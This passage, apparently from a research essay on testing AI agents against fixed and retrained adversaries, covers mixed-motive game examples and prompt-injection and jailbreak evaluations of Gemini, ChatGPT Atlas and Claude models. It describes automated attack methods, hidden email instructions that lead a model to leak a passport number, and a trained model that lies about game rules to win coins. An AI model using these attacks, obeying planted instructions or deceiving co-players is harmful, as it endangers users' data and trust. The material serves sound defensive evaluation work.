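Training on the retired material may also bring diminishing returns. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses benchmarks that alternate between collecting new data and fitting a new model. It proves that the model improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, and that label errors make the results worse. The theory is about classifiers and may not apply directly to co-players, but the hardened Go programs also remained beatable after nine rounds.

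### Limited score feedback

An evaluator can limit how often developers submit agents, round the scores, or use a method such as the Ladder. These measures address selection and adaptive reuse, but they have no effect on leakage or staleness and work poorly for small suites. Ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's error bound for 200 submissions is about 0.08 with 10,000 independent test examples but about 0.5 with 43. A bound of 0.5 is nearly useless when scores range from 0 to 1.

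A developer may also get around the limits by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A large company could gain the same advantage within the rules if several of its teams submitted agents separately.

Limited feedback also makes the suite less useful for finding faults. A developer who sees only a rounded total can't tell whether the buyer lost to the seller that stalls or the one that invents rival bids. One compromise is to publish detailed results for an open set of sellers and only a pass or fail for a hidden set. Even a pass or fail gives the developer some information, so the number of attempts still needs a limit.

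### Versioning

Rotation makes it harder to compare agents over time. If this year's buyer scores 0.55 on the new suite and last year's scored 0.60 on the old one, the new buyer may be worse or the new sellers may be tougher. Evaluators can separate these explanations by giving every suite a version number and running some agents on both versions.

They should also record when the suite became public and when the agent's training data ended, since an agent can't have learned about the suite from the web if its training data ended before the suite was public. Readers can estimate the selection error from the formula above if developers report how many versions they tested and for how many episodes. That estimate would still be too low if the developer used each score to design the next version.

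Versioning doesn't prevent overfitting of any kind, and it can't keep old results up to date. If version 3 of the suite adds a seller that refuses five times, a pass on version 2 no longer shows that a buyer meets the current standard. Developers would have to keep every released buyer working so that evaluators could retest it.

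## Is a retrained adversary the worst case for a cooperative agent?

Evaluators have good reason to train a new adversary against each agent when a fixed suite is stale or overfitted, but they also have to decide what that adversary should aim for. Maximising its own reward and doing the most harm to the agent are the same goal in a two-player zero-sum game, but they can require very different behaviour in a mixed-motive game.

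### A ten-round example

In each round of a ten-round game, two players each choose to claim or yield. If both yield, each gets 2. If only one claims, the claimer gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both claim, neither gets anything. The evaluated agent, a *retaliator*, yields until the other player claims, and then claims in every remaining round.

Suppose an adversary wants as many points as possible and first claims in round k. It earns 2 in each earlier round and 3 in round k. After that the agent always claims, so the adversary does best to yield for 1 point a round. Its total is

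2(k − 1) + 3 + (10 − k) = k + 11.

The total is highest when k = 10, so the adversary's best response is to claim only in the last round. It then gets 21, one more than if it had never claimed, and the agent gets 19. This agent would therefore look almost impossible to hurt, even when tested against a perfectly trained adversary.

A co-player that claims in every round, whatever the agent does, leaves the agent with 1 point from the first round and nothing afterwards. No other strategy leaves the agent with less. But this co-player earns only 3 points itself, so an adversary rewarded for its own points would drop the strategy even if it found it during training.

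A fixed suite would expose the problem immediately if it included a program that always claims. An adversary retrained to minimise the agent's payoff should expose it too, so if a retrained adversary misses the problem, the cause is its goal rather than the retraining itself.

The adversary that waits until the last round is *deterrable* because it holds back when it would lose more from retaliation than it could gain. The always-claimer keeps claiming no matter how much it loses, so it is *committed*.

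The two kinds of adversary can also rank agents in opposite orders:

| Agent | Payoff against an adversary that maximises its own payoff | Lowest possible payoff | Payoff with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Retaliates | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Always claims | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always claims does best against the payoff-maximising adversary, which gives way to it in every round, but it gets nothing against a copy of itself. The agent that always yields has the best worst case, since no agent could guarantee itself more than 10, but it encourages every co-player to take 30. An evaluator who used only one of the first two columns would pick one of these extremes. The retaliator is arguably the best of the three against self-interested strangers, and the worst-case column shows how much it can lose if a stranger ignores its threat.

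### Why a co-player might ignore its own interests

Game theory distinguishes two kinds of robustness. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) calls a set of strategies *resilient* if players who deviate from it don't gain, and *immune* if their deviation doesn't hurt anyone else. In its example, a group of bargainers each get 2 if everyone stays at the table. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody gains by leaving, alone or in a group, so an adversary that maximised its own payoff would stay. Testing with that adversary would not reveal that a single departure cuts the payoff of everyone who stays from 2 to 0.

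Such departures are plausible. Halpern lists faulty computers, players who misunderstand the game, and players who want something that the payoffs leave out. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for instance, sharing files brought a user no benefit and some legal risk, yet the top 1% of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A buying agent could meet a seller whose software never lowers its price, or a rival willing to lose money to drive the buyer's owner out of a market.

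Full immunity may be too strict a requirement, since some games have no strategy that is both resilient and immune. In the claim-or-yield game, the most any agent can guarantee is 10 points, half of what two cooperating players get. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's worst case with the best guarantee available in that game, rather than with its payoff when everyone cooperates. The retaliator's worst case is 9 points below that guarantee.

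A payoff-maximising adversary can also be even milder than the best response. Halpern points out that the best response to *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is to cooperate until the final round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then defect. That requires counting the rounds, which may not be worthwhile if using memory lowers the player's payoff. An adversary in the claim-or-yield game that couldn't tell which round it was in might never claim, and the retaliator would then appear to have no weakness.

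### Choosing the adversary's reward

Much of the research on retrained adversaries avoids this problem by using zero-sum games. Czempin and Gleave chose them because the adversary's goal is obvious. They also expect agents trained in games that allow mutual gain to be easier to exploit, since such agents may have learned to cooperate in ways others can take advantage of. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues report that the success of earlier attacks depended heavily on the zero-sum assumption, and they gave their adversary a different goal.

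One common alternative is to reward the adversary for its own gain minus the agent's. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the reward that earlier work used outside zero-sum games. This reward fails in the claim-or-yield game. The adversary that claims only in the last round beats the agent 21 to 19, and the one that always claims beats it 3 to 1. Both win by 2 points, the largest lead possible, so they earn the same reward even though the first leaves the agent with 19 points and the second leaves it with 1.

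Rewarding the adversary for lowering the agent's payoff is more direct. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a real attacker may not know the agent's rewards. This is less of a problem for an evaluator, who usually has to define the agent's payoff anyway to score the test.

A purely hostile reward has a different drawback in cooperative tasks. The adversary can refuse to help or ruin the task for both sides, which Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call *self-sabotage* in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In their small example, the agent chooses A or B, and its partner has a move, E, that gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent does. A hostile partner always plays E, so the developer learns nothing about how to improve the agent.

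Their remedy is to allow only adversaries that would be sensible partners for somebody. With u(π, σ) again as the evaluated agent's payoff, the adversary looks for

the lowest u(π, σ) over strategies σ that are a best response to at least one possible partner π′.

This rules out E, so if the agent always plays A, the adversary plays D, the right move for a partner who plays B. The agent can learn from that by playing B some of the time. An equal mixture of A and B guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any adversary that meets the condition.

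Lauffer and colleagues train such an adversary with a practice partner called a *manipulator*. The adversary tries only to do well with the manipulator. The manipulator learns to behave in ways that teach the adversary habits that will hurt the evaluated agent. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

In the claim-or-yield game, the condition would still allow the always-claimer, because claiming every time is the best response to someone who always yields. Suppose the players also had a third option, burning, that took 5 points from each of them. The condition would rule out a co-player that burned in every round, since it would do better against any partner by never burning. The condition therefore keeps committed adversaries that are merely greedy and removes those that do damage for no gain. That is useful for training, but a release test for an agent that will face such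 destructive adversaries should include them.

### Language models in a trust game

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries against frozen language models in a mixed-motive game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They send each other one message and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If their requests add up to more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round.

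The two players do best jointly if they are honest about their hands and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each and average 27.5.

The adversary was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model that learned by reinforcement learning to maximise its own reward. Its first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The adversary did poorly for about 50 training steps, then began to earn more while GPT-OSS-120B earned less, and the gap kept widening. It had learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, for example, it would say that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one transcript it reasoned about the arithmetic without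 considering that the other player might be lying.

The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran that test only once because of the cost. Both models date from 2025 and used little reasoning, so the results are limited evidence about newer models or higher reasoning settings.

They then tested agents trained with a method called Advantage Alignment. Let A_t be the agent's *advantage* in round t, meaning how much better it did from that round on than in comparable games, and let B_t be the co-player's advantage. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent's behaviour in round t a credit of A_t. Advantage Alignment gives it

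A_t + βγ B_t Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_k,

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours behaviour that also helps the co-player. If it has been doing badly, training favours behaviour that hurts the co-player. The resulting agents mostly cooperate but retaliate when the other player gets greedy.

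Piche and colleagues froze these agents and trained a new adversary against them, and the adversary learned to cooperate. This result is more convincing because the same training method had already found an exploit against GPT-OSS-120B in this game. The researchers repeated the test with eight Advantage Alignment agents from separate training runs, but two of those runs had produced greedy agents, which may resist exploitation without encouraging cooperation.

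They also paired the agents with others that had not trained against them. The greedy agents below had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on their own reward, and the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards. These are the average rewards per round:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy agent with greedy agent | 27.5 | 27.5 |
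| Cooperator with greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The greedy agents act as committed adversaries. They keep asking for everything, even though they earn only 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, less than another Advantage Alignment agent would. Facing them reduces the Advantage Alignment agent's reward by more than a third, from 41.6 to 26.2. The adversary trained against the Advantage Alignment agent did not reveal that loss, because it earned more by cooperating.

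Still, 26.2 is close to the best average a player can guarantee in this game. A player who always asks for ten coins gets at least five, so it can be sure of an average of 27.5. Retaliation reduces the agent's payoff only a little here because two greedy players still share the coins. In the claim-or-yield game, a clash leaves both players with nothing, so the agent loses almost everything by retaliating. The damage a committed adversary can do therefore depends heavily on what happens when neither side backs down.

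An adversary trained to harm the Advantage Alignment agent might still push it below 26.2, for example by lying about the hands. Piche and colleagues didn't try this, and they say a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in games that aren't zero-sum. Their adversary also had little reason to look for harmful moves. If it held the losing hand in the last round and asked a cooperating agent for all ten coins, it would gain 5 and the agent would lose 50. Since it holds the losing hand half the time, the gain averages 0.25 per round over the whole game, which would be almost invisible on a learning curve.

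### A defector that training did not find

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) compared trained and committed adversaries directly. In his game, six agents play for 100 steps, and each step offers one unit of a resource. If one agent claims the unit, it gets all of it. If several claim it, a fraction c is lost and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent with the least so far.

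The cooperators share one policy, which rewards them for a high average and for equal earnings. Savcı trained some teams against a fixed defector that always claims, and others against a growing league of learned exploiters. He then froze each team's policy and trained a new defector to maximise its own earnings. He measured exploitation by

ρ = 6 × (the defector's earnings) / (the total earnings of all six agents).

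A score of 1 means that the defector got exactly its fair share, and 6 means that it got everything.

| Team's training | Tested against | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defector | New trained defector | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League | New trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League (separate runs) | Trained or always-claiming defector, whichever scored higher | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

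Against the trained defector, league training clearly succeeded and worked best at c = 0.9. When the evaluation also included a two-line script that always claims, c = 0.9 was the league teams' weakest setting, and the defector took about two thirds of everything the six agents received.

The trained defector behaved much like the adversary in the ten-round example. It claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the game, then claimed on about 65% of the remaining steps, when little time was left for retaliation. Savcı concludes that the teams could deter defectors but were not immune to them. Their threat to retaliate also becomes harder to sustain as c rises, because a cooperator that contests a lone defector's claim gets (1 − c)/2, which is 0.35 units at c = 0.3 and 0.05 at c = 0.9.

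A simple script could beat an adversary trained to earn as much as possible if the training fell short. Another possible explanation is that ρ measures the defector's share of the total, while the trained defector was maximising the amount it earned. At c = 0.9, the six agents received about 96 units in total when the defector was trained, which would give the defector roughly 19. If the runs with the always-claimer were all similar, its ρ of 3.93 would correspond to only about 9 to 14 units, because the clashes destroyed so much. The script would then have taken a larger share of a much smaller total and earned less than the trained defector.

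When a defector claims on every step, cooperators get something only by clashing with it. At c = 0.9, even if all five cooperators claim on every step, they share five sixths of 0.1 units per step, or about 8.3 units over the game. Each gets less than 2 units, compared with about 15 against the trained defector. The committed defector therefore harms them far more than the jump in ρ suggests.

A low ρ can also hide waste. Savcı tested SOTO, an existing method for training fair teams, and its agents learned to claim all the time, like the agent in the ten-round example that always claims. No defector could get more than its fair share, so SOTO scored a perfect 1.0. But at c = 0.9 its teams destroyed 90% of the resource even when no defector was present.

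These results come from one researcher's own simplified game, though he found the same weakness in teams trained with three other fairness objectives. Those teams scored between 4.07 and 4.76 at c = 0.9 when he included the script. He ran the script only against league-trained teams. It would be useful to run it against the teams trained against a fixed defector, since they practised against exactly this opponent and might well score higher than the league-trained teams.

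### Games with many players

In games with more than two players, copies of the frozen agent can protect each other from an exploiter. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) used the same one-against-six Diplomacy test as Gray and colleagues in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, with a break-even score of 14.3%.

The exploiter searches for good moves instead of training a new network. Each turn, it draws a set of candidate moves, tries them against samples of what the other players might do, and picks the one rated highest by a value network, which predicts the final score. The strongest exploiters scored 48%. A limited version used the same candidate moves and value network for every agent, to make comparisons fairer. Its results depended on how many samples it used. Against one agent, its margin over the break-even score rose from 0.8 percentage points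 with one sample to 12.9 with four.

Anthony and colleagues warn that an agent could do well on the limited test without being good at Diplomacy. Copies of the agent might all play moves fixed in advance and attack anyone who played differently. An exploiter would then face six united opponents and score close to zero, making the agent look extremely robust. But one copy playing against six agents from other developers would have no allies and would treat all six as enemies.

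This is deterrence again, but it works only if there are enough copies to carry out the threat. An evaluator can check for it by replacing some copies with unrelated agents. If the exploiter's score rises sharply, the low exploitability came at least partly from the alliance.

Diplomacy's scores always add up to 100%, but with seven players, one player's gain need not equal another's loss. Suppose an exploiter playing against six copies of an agent targets and eliminates one, and the other five take over its share. The exploiter still scores 14.3% and the five survivors score about 17.1% each. The average over the six copies is unchanged, so the measured exploitability is zero, even though one copy lost everything. To find this weakness, an evaluator would have to reward the exploiter for lowering one particular copy's score.

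## How can the two methods be combined, and at what cost?

A developer who can't train adversaries against every version of an agent can run the fixed suite on all of them and train adversaries against only the most promising few. How much this saves depends mainly on how long each adversary takes to train.

### An illustrative budget

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 20 candidate versions of the buying agent and a suite of 40 sellers. Each seller plays 200 episodes against each candidate. Training an adversary takes a million episodes, and the developer trains three adversaries per candidate because any single run may fail. Each episode costs 2 cents.

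| Plan | Episodes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suite, one candidate | 8,000 | €160 |
| Three trained adversaries, one candidate | 3 million | €60,000 |
| Suite, all 20 candidates | 160,000 | €3,200 |
| Trained adversaries, all 20 candidates | 60 million | €1.2 million |
| Suite for all 20, then trained adversaries for two finalists | 6.16 million | €123,200 |

Screening cuts the cost by about 90%. The suite accounts for less than 3% of what remains, so doubling its size would increase the total only slightly.

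The saving shrinks or disappears if attacks can be found with few queries. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three automated methods to attack Google's Gemini 2.5 model. In one email scenario, the methods needed 2,160, 1,560 and 12,519 queries to find their best attacks. The total, about 16,000, is only twice what one run of the example suite takes, although it covers a single scenario. With so few queries needed, a developer might as well attack all 20 candidates. The million-episode figure is more realistic for adversaries that have to learn a long game by trial and error.

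### What screening gets wrong

Screening can discard the most robust candidate. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the uniform player came last on the suite, although no opponent can exploit it. If a suite's ranking were unrelated to the candidates' worst cases, the most robust of 20 candidates would have a 10% chance of being one of the two finalists. Screening can also favour candidates that happen to do well against the suite's particular sellers or that got lucky in a short test.

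Using the suite to reject clear failures is therefore safer than using it to rank the rest. The developer could pick one finalist for its high suite score and draw the other at random from the candidates that passed. After training six adversaries against the two finalists, the developer can run all six against all 20 candidates, which takes another 24,000 episodes and costs €480. If a discarded candidate withstands adversaries that beat both finalists, the developer should train new adversaries against it before passing it, because the first six were trained only against the finalists.

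### What developers publish

Some AI companies already use both methods to test for prompt injection. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind hid instructions in an email or calendar invitation that a user asks Gemini to summarise. The instructions tell Gemini to leak private information from the conversation, such as the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

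One attack method, TAP, grows a tree of candidate texts and keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the action the attacker wants. In another, Actor-Critic, one language model writes the text and a second suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random word fragments and keeps any that make the attack more likely to succeed.

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks like these. They then replayed attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts, and the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. When they optimised new attacks to steal passport numbers, Gemini 2.5 looked much less secure:

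| Scenario | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The replayed attacks covered a different mix of tools and private data, so the new optimisation doesn't explain all of the gap between 18% and 94.6%. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why the calendar scenario improved less under TAP. All three methods had helped generate the training data, so an unfamiliar method might do even better.

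Attacks optimised against an undefended model can still be useful after a defence is added. In an earlier test, Shi and colleagues added eight defences to Gemini 2.0 one at a time and compared these older attacks with new ones optimised against each defence. The older attacks did better in 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, so an evaluator who ran only the new attacks would have overrated the defences in those cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the optimiser poor feedback without removing the weakness.

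OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the company's browser agent. The attacker can first test an idea in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. In one attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, much as a league does. The post gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each round helps.

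Anthropic published more figures in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
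|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and 10 in browsing. A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious problem when an attacker can try many times. Only 0.56% of the coding attacks on Opus 5 worked, but the attacker got through at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Mythos 5 did well in coding and badly in browsing, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no browsing attack succeeded against Opus 5.

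These tests differ in how closely the attacker adapts to the new model. In coding, Anthropic's contractor optimised the attacker on earlier models and transferred it to the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, the comparison favours Opus 5. In computer use, the attacker optimised directly on the test cases, and Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by a similar factor, so transfer is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in coding. The browsing attacks came from professional human attackers.

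### A point release that lost ground

Robustness can also get worse from one version to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An attacking language model tried to get each model to comply. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges, all language models from different companies, rated the response as harmful.

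All three models faced TAP and a persuasion attack, which rewrites the request once, for example as a researcher's question, and gets no feedback.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
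| TAP success rate, counting only attempts with a response | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion success rate, counting only attempts with a response | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Overall, Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less robust than either. On child-safety requests, however, TAP's success rate fell from 10.17% against Fable 5 to 5.49% against Fable 5.1.

A fixed set of disguises, such as encoded text and stock role-play prompts, would have revealed very little. It succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Franco didn't run it on Fable 5.1.

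Much of Fable 5's apparent strength against TAP came from not responding. When it did respond, TAP succeeded almost as often as against Opus 4.8. A buying agent that walked away from most sellers would look robust for the same reason, so an evaluator should also report how many good deals the agent makes with ordinary sellers. Under persuasion, the differences between the models remain even when attempts without a response are excluded.

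The comparison with Fable 5.1 is flawed because the attacker changed too, as Franco acknowledges. A newer language model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, and in TAP it also scored its own attempts. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts. Instead, persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while TAP succeeded less than twice as often. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a persuasion attack gets only one attempt at the wording and so may benefit more from a model that writes better. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hadn't done so.

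### Making retrained scores comparable

Franco's problem will recur, because evaluators want to use the strongest attacker they can get. They can use it and still compare agents fairly if they keep the old agents and run the new attacker on them too.

Every agent in a comparison should face adversaries trained with the same algorithm, budget, starting points and number of runs. Suppose two buyers have the same weakness, and each training run has a 40% chance of finding it. At least one of three runs would find it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so a buyer tested with one run would look safer than a buyer tested with three. Starting points matter because an adversary that first trained against one buyer has a head start against similar buyers.

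A single final score also doesn't show how hard the weakness was to find. Plotting the agent's payoff against the compute spent on the adversary is more informative. Two buyers might both end up losing every deal, one after the adversary has practised for 50,000 episodes and the other after 800,000. Tseng and colleagues report progress this way for one adversary they trained against the Go network hardened over nine rounds. After about 500 GPU-days, the adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended network, so at that level of search the defence hadn't made an attack any slower to train.

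The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts at test time. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, which neither figure shows alone.

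Evaluators also need several kinds of adversary. If Beam Search were the only adversary, Google would seem to have solved the calendar problem, but TAP still succeeded nearly every time.

If every adversary fails, the evaluator must check that the training method can find a weakness at all. Timbers and colleagues did this with agents of known exploitability, as did Naboulsi. For an agent too complex to analyse, the evaluator can plant a weakness in a copy. One copy of the buyer might accept any price after two refusals, another after five and a third after eight. Because the buyer has a 10% risk of leaving after each refusal, a seller that refuses half of all offers would reach these points in about 20%, 2% and 0.2% of its practice deals. If training finds the first two weaknesses but not the third, a failure against the real buyer is weak evidence about weaknesses as rare as the third. Testing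 each copy takes as much work as testing a real candidate, although one set of copies can serve for several similar candidates.

Finally, the evaluator should run every adversary against every agent and judge each agent by its worst result. In Go, this comparison revealed adversaries that had stalled in training. It would also identify cases like those in the Gemini tests, where an attack optimised against a different target worked better than one optimised against the agent being tested.

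### How much access and computing power should the adversary have?

Security researchers usually assume a powerful attacker. Nasr and colleagues give theirs ample computing power and, in the strictest setting, full knowledge of the model, because they want to measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of a particular attacker. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no true security. OpenAI gives its attacker access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders lack, in the hope of finding attacks before outsiders do.

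Anthropic gives the attacker similar advantages but calls this deliberately permissive, because real attackers typically don't know the details of the target system and are easier to detect when they make repeated attempts. This objection applies more strongly to co-players that need millions of practice games. A seller who made 1,000 deals a day with the buying agent would need almost three years to reach a million, and the developer would probably have replaced the agent by then.

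But a popular agent deals with many people. If it made 50,000 deals a day on a large marketplace, it would reach a million in 20 days. TAP needed 2,160 queries in the email scenario, so a seller who made 1,000 deals a day with the agent could complete an equally efficient attack in under three days. Sellers can also practise on a similar agent and adapt the resulting attack.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A powerful adversary helps to establish whether a weakness exists, while a realistic one shows how likely a stranger is to find it. The plot of payoff against compute can serve both purposes if the evaluator marks what a real attacker could afford. This depends first on how outsiders can reach the agent:

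| Who can reach the agent | Access for the adversary | Budget for the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download its weights | Everything, including its parameters | As much as the evaluator can afford, since attackers can practise in private |
| Anyone can use it through a public interface | Its outputs for any input | As many queries as an attacker could make from several accounts before the developer noticed |
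| Only co-players in real deals | What a co-player sees | Unlimited practice on similar agents, then a limited number of episodes against the real one |

The testing budget should also grow with the amount of money at stake. In the earlier example, the seller who learned to refuse five times earned about €35 per deal instead of €20. If finding that tactic cost €60,000, the seller would recover the money after about 4,000 deals. A test with a much smaller budget could miss an attack that a real seller would profit from finding. This calculation doesn't cover a rival who is willing to lose money to harm the buyer.

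### A combined protocol

The evaluator freezes the agent, then sets the pass marks and budgets before seeing any results. The evaluator first runs the tests that need the fewest resources, because one clear failure is enough to block a release. The episode counts continue the illustrative example and apply to one finalist.

1. **Run the suite (8,000 episodes).** It should contain a hidden part and the exploiters that beat earlier versions.
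2. **Train warm-started adversaries (three runs of 100,000 episodes).** They start from the exploiters that did best in step 1 and look for new variants of known attacks.
3. **Train adversaries from scratch (three runs of a million episodes).** They take longer but are less tied to old tactics. The same training method should also find the weaknesses planted in the copies.
4. **Test committed types (about a million episodes).** Ten scripted sellers follow one tactic whatever it costs them, such as never lowering the price. One more adversary trains to reduce the buyer's payoff, with no reward for its own profit.
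5. **Run the full table.** Every new adversary plays fresh episodes against both finalists, the discarded candidates and the previous release.
6. **Add each new exploiter to the next version of the suite.** The evaluator records which agent it trained against and how much training it took.

Steps 1 to 4 take about 4.3 million episodes. If a warm-started adversary exposes a clear failure, the evaluator can stop after 308,000, or 7% of the total. If the developer then repairs the agent, the evaluator has to restart steps 2 to 4 against the repaired version.

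The record in step 6 matters because a suite built from exploiters is harder on the agents those exploiters were trained against. For example, Anthropic's card uses a benchmark of 1,130 prompt injections from a public contest, chosen because they worked on several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in that contest, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable with the others.

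A growing suite also costs more to run, so evaluators may want to drop adversaries that no longer beat any agent. Anthropic retired an older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. That makes sense for a test meant to rank models, but an evaluator should still run old attacks occasionally to check for lost robustness. Persuasion worked so rarely against Fable 5 that it would have been an obvious attack to drop, but it was almost as effective as TAP against Fable 5.1.
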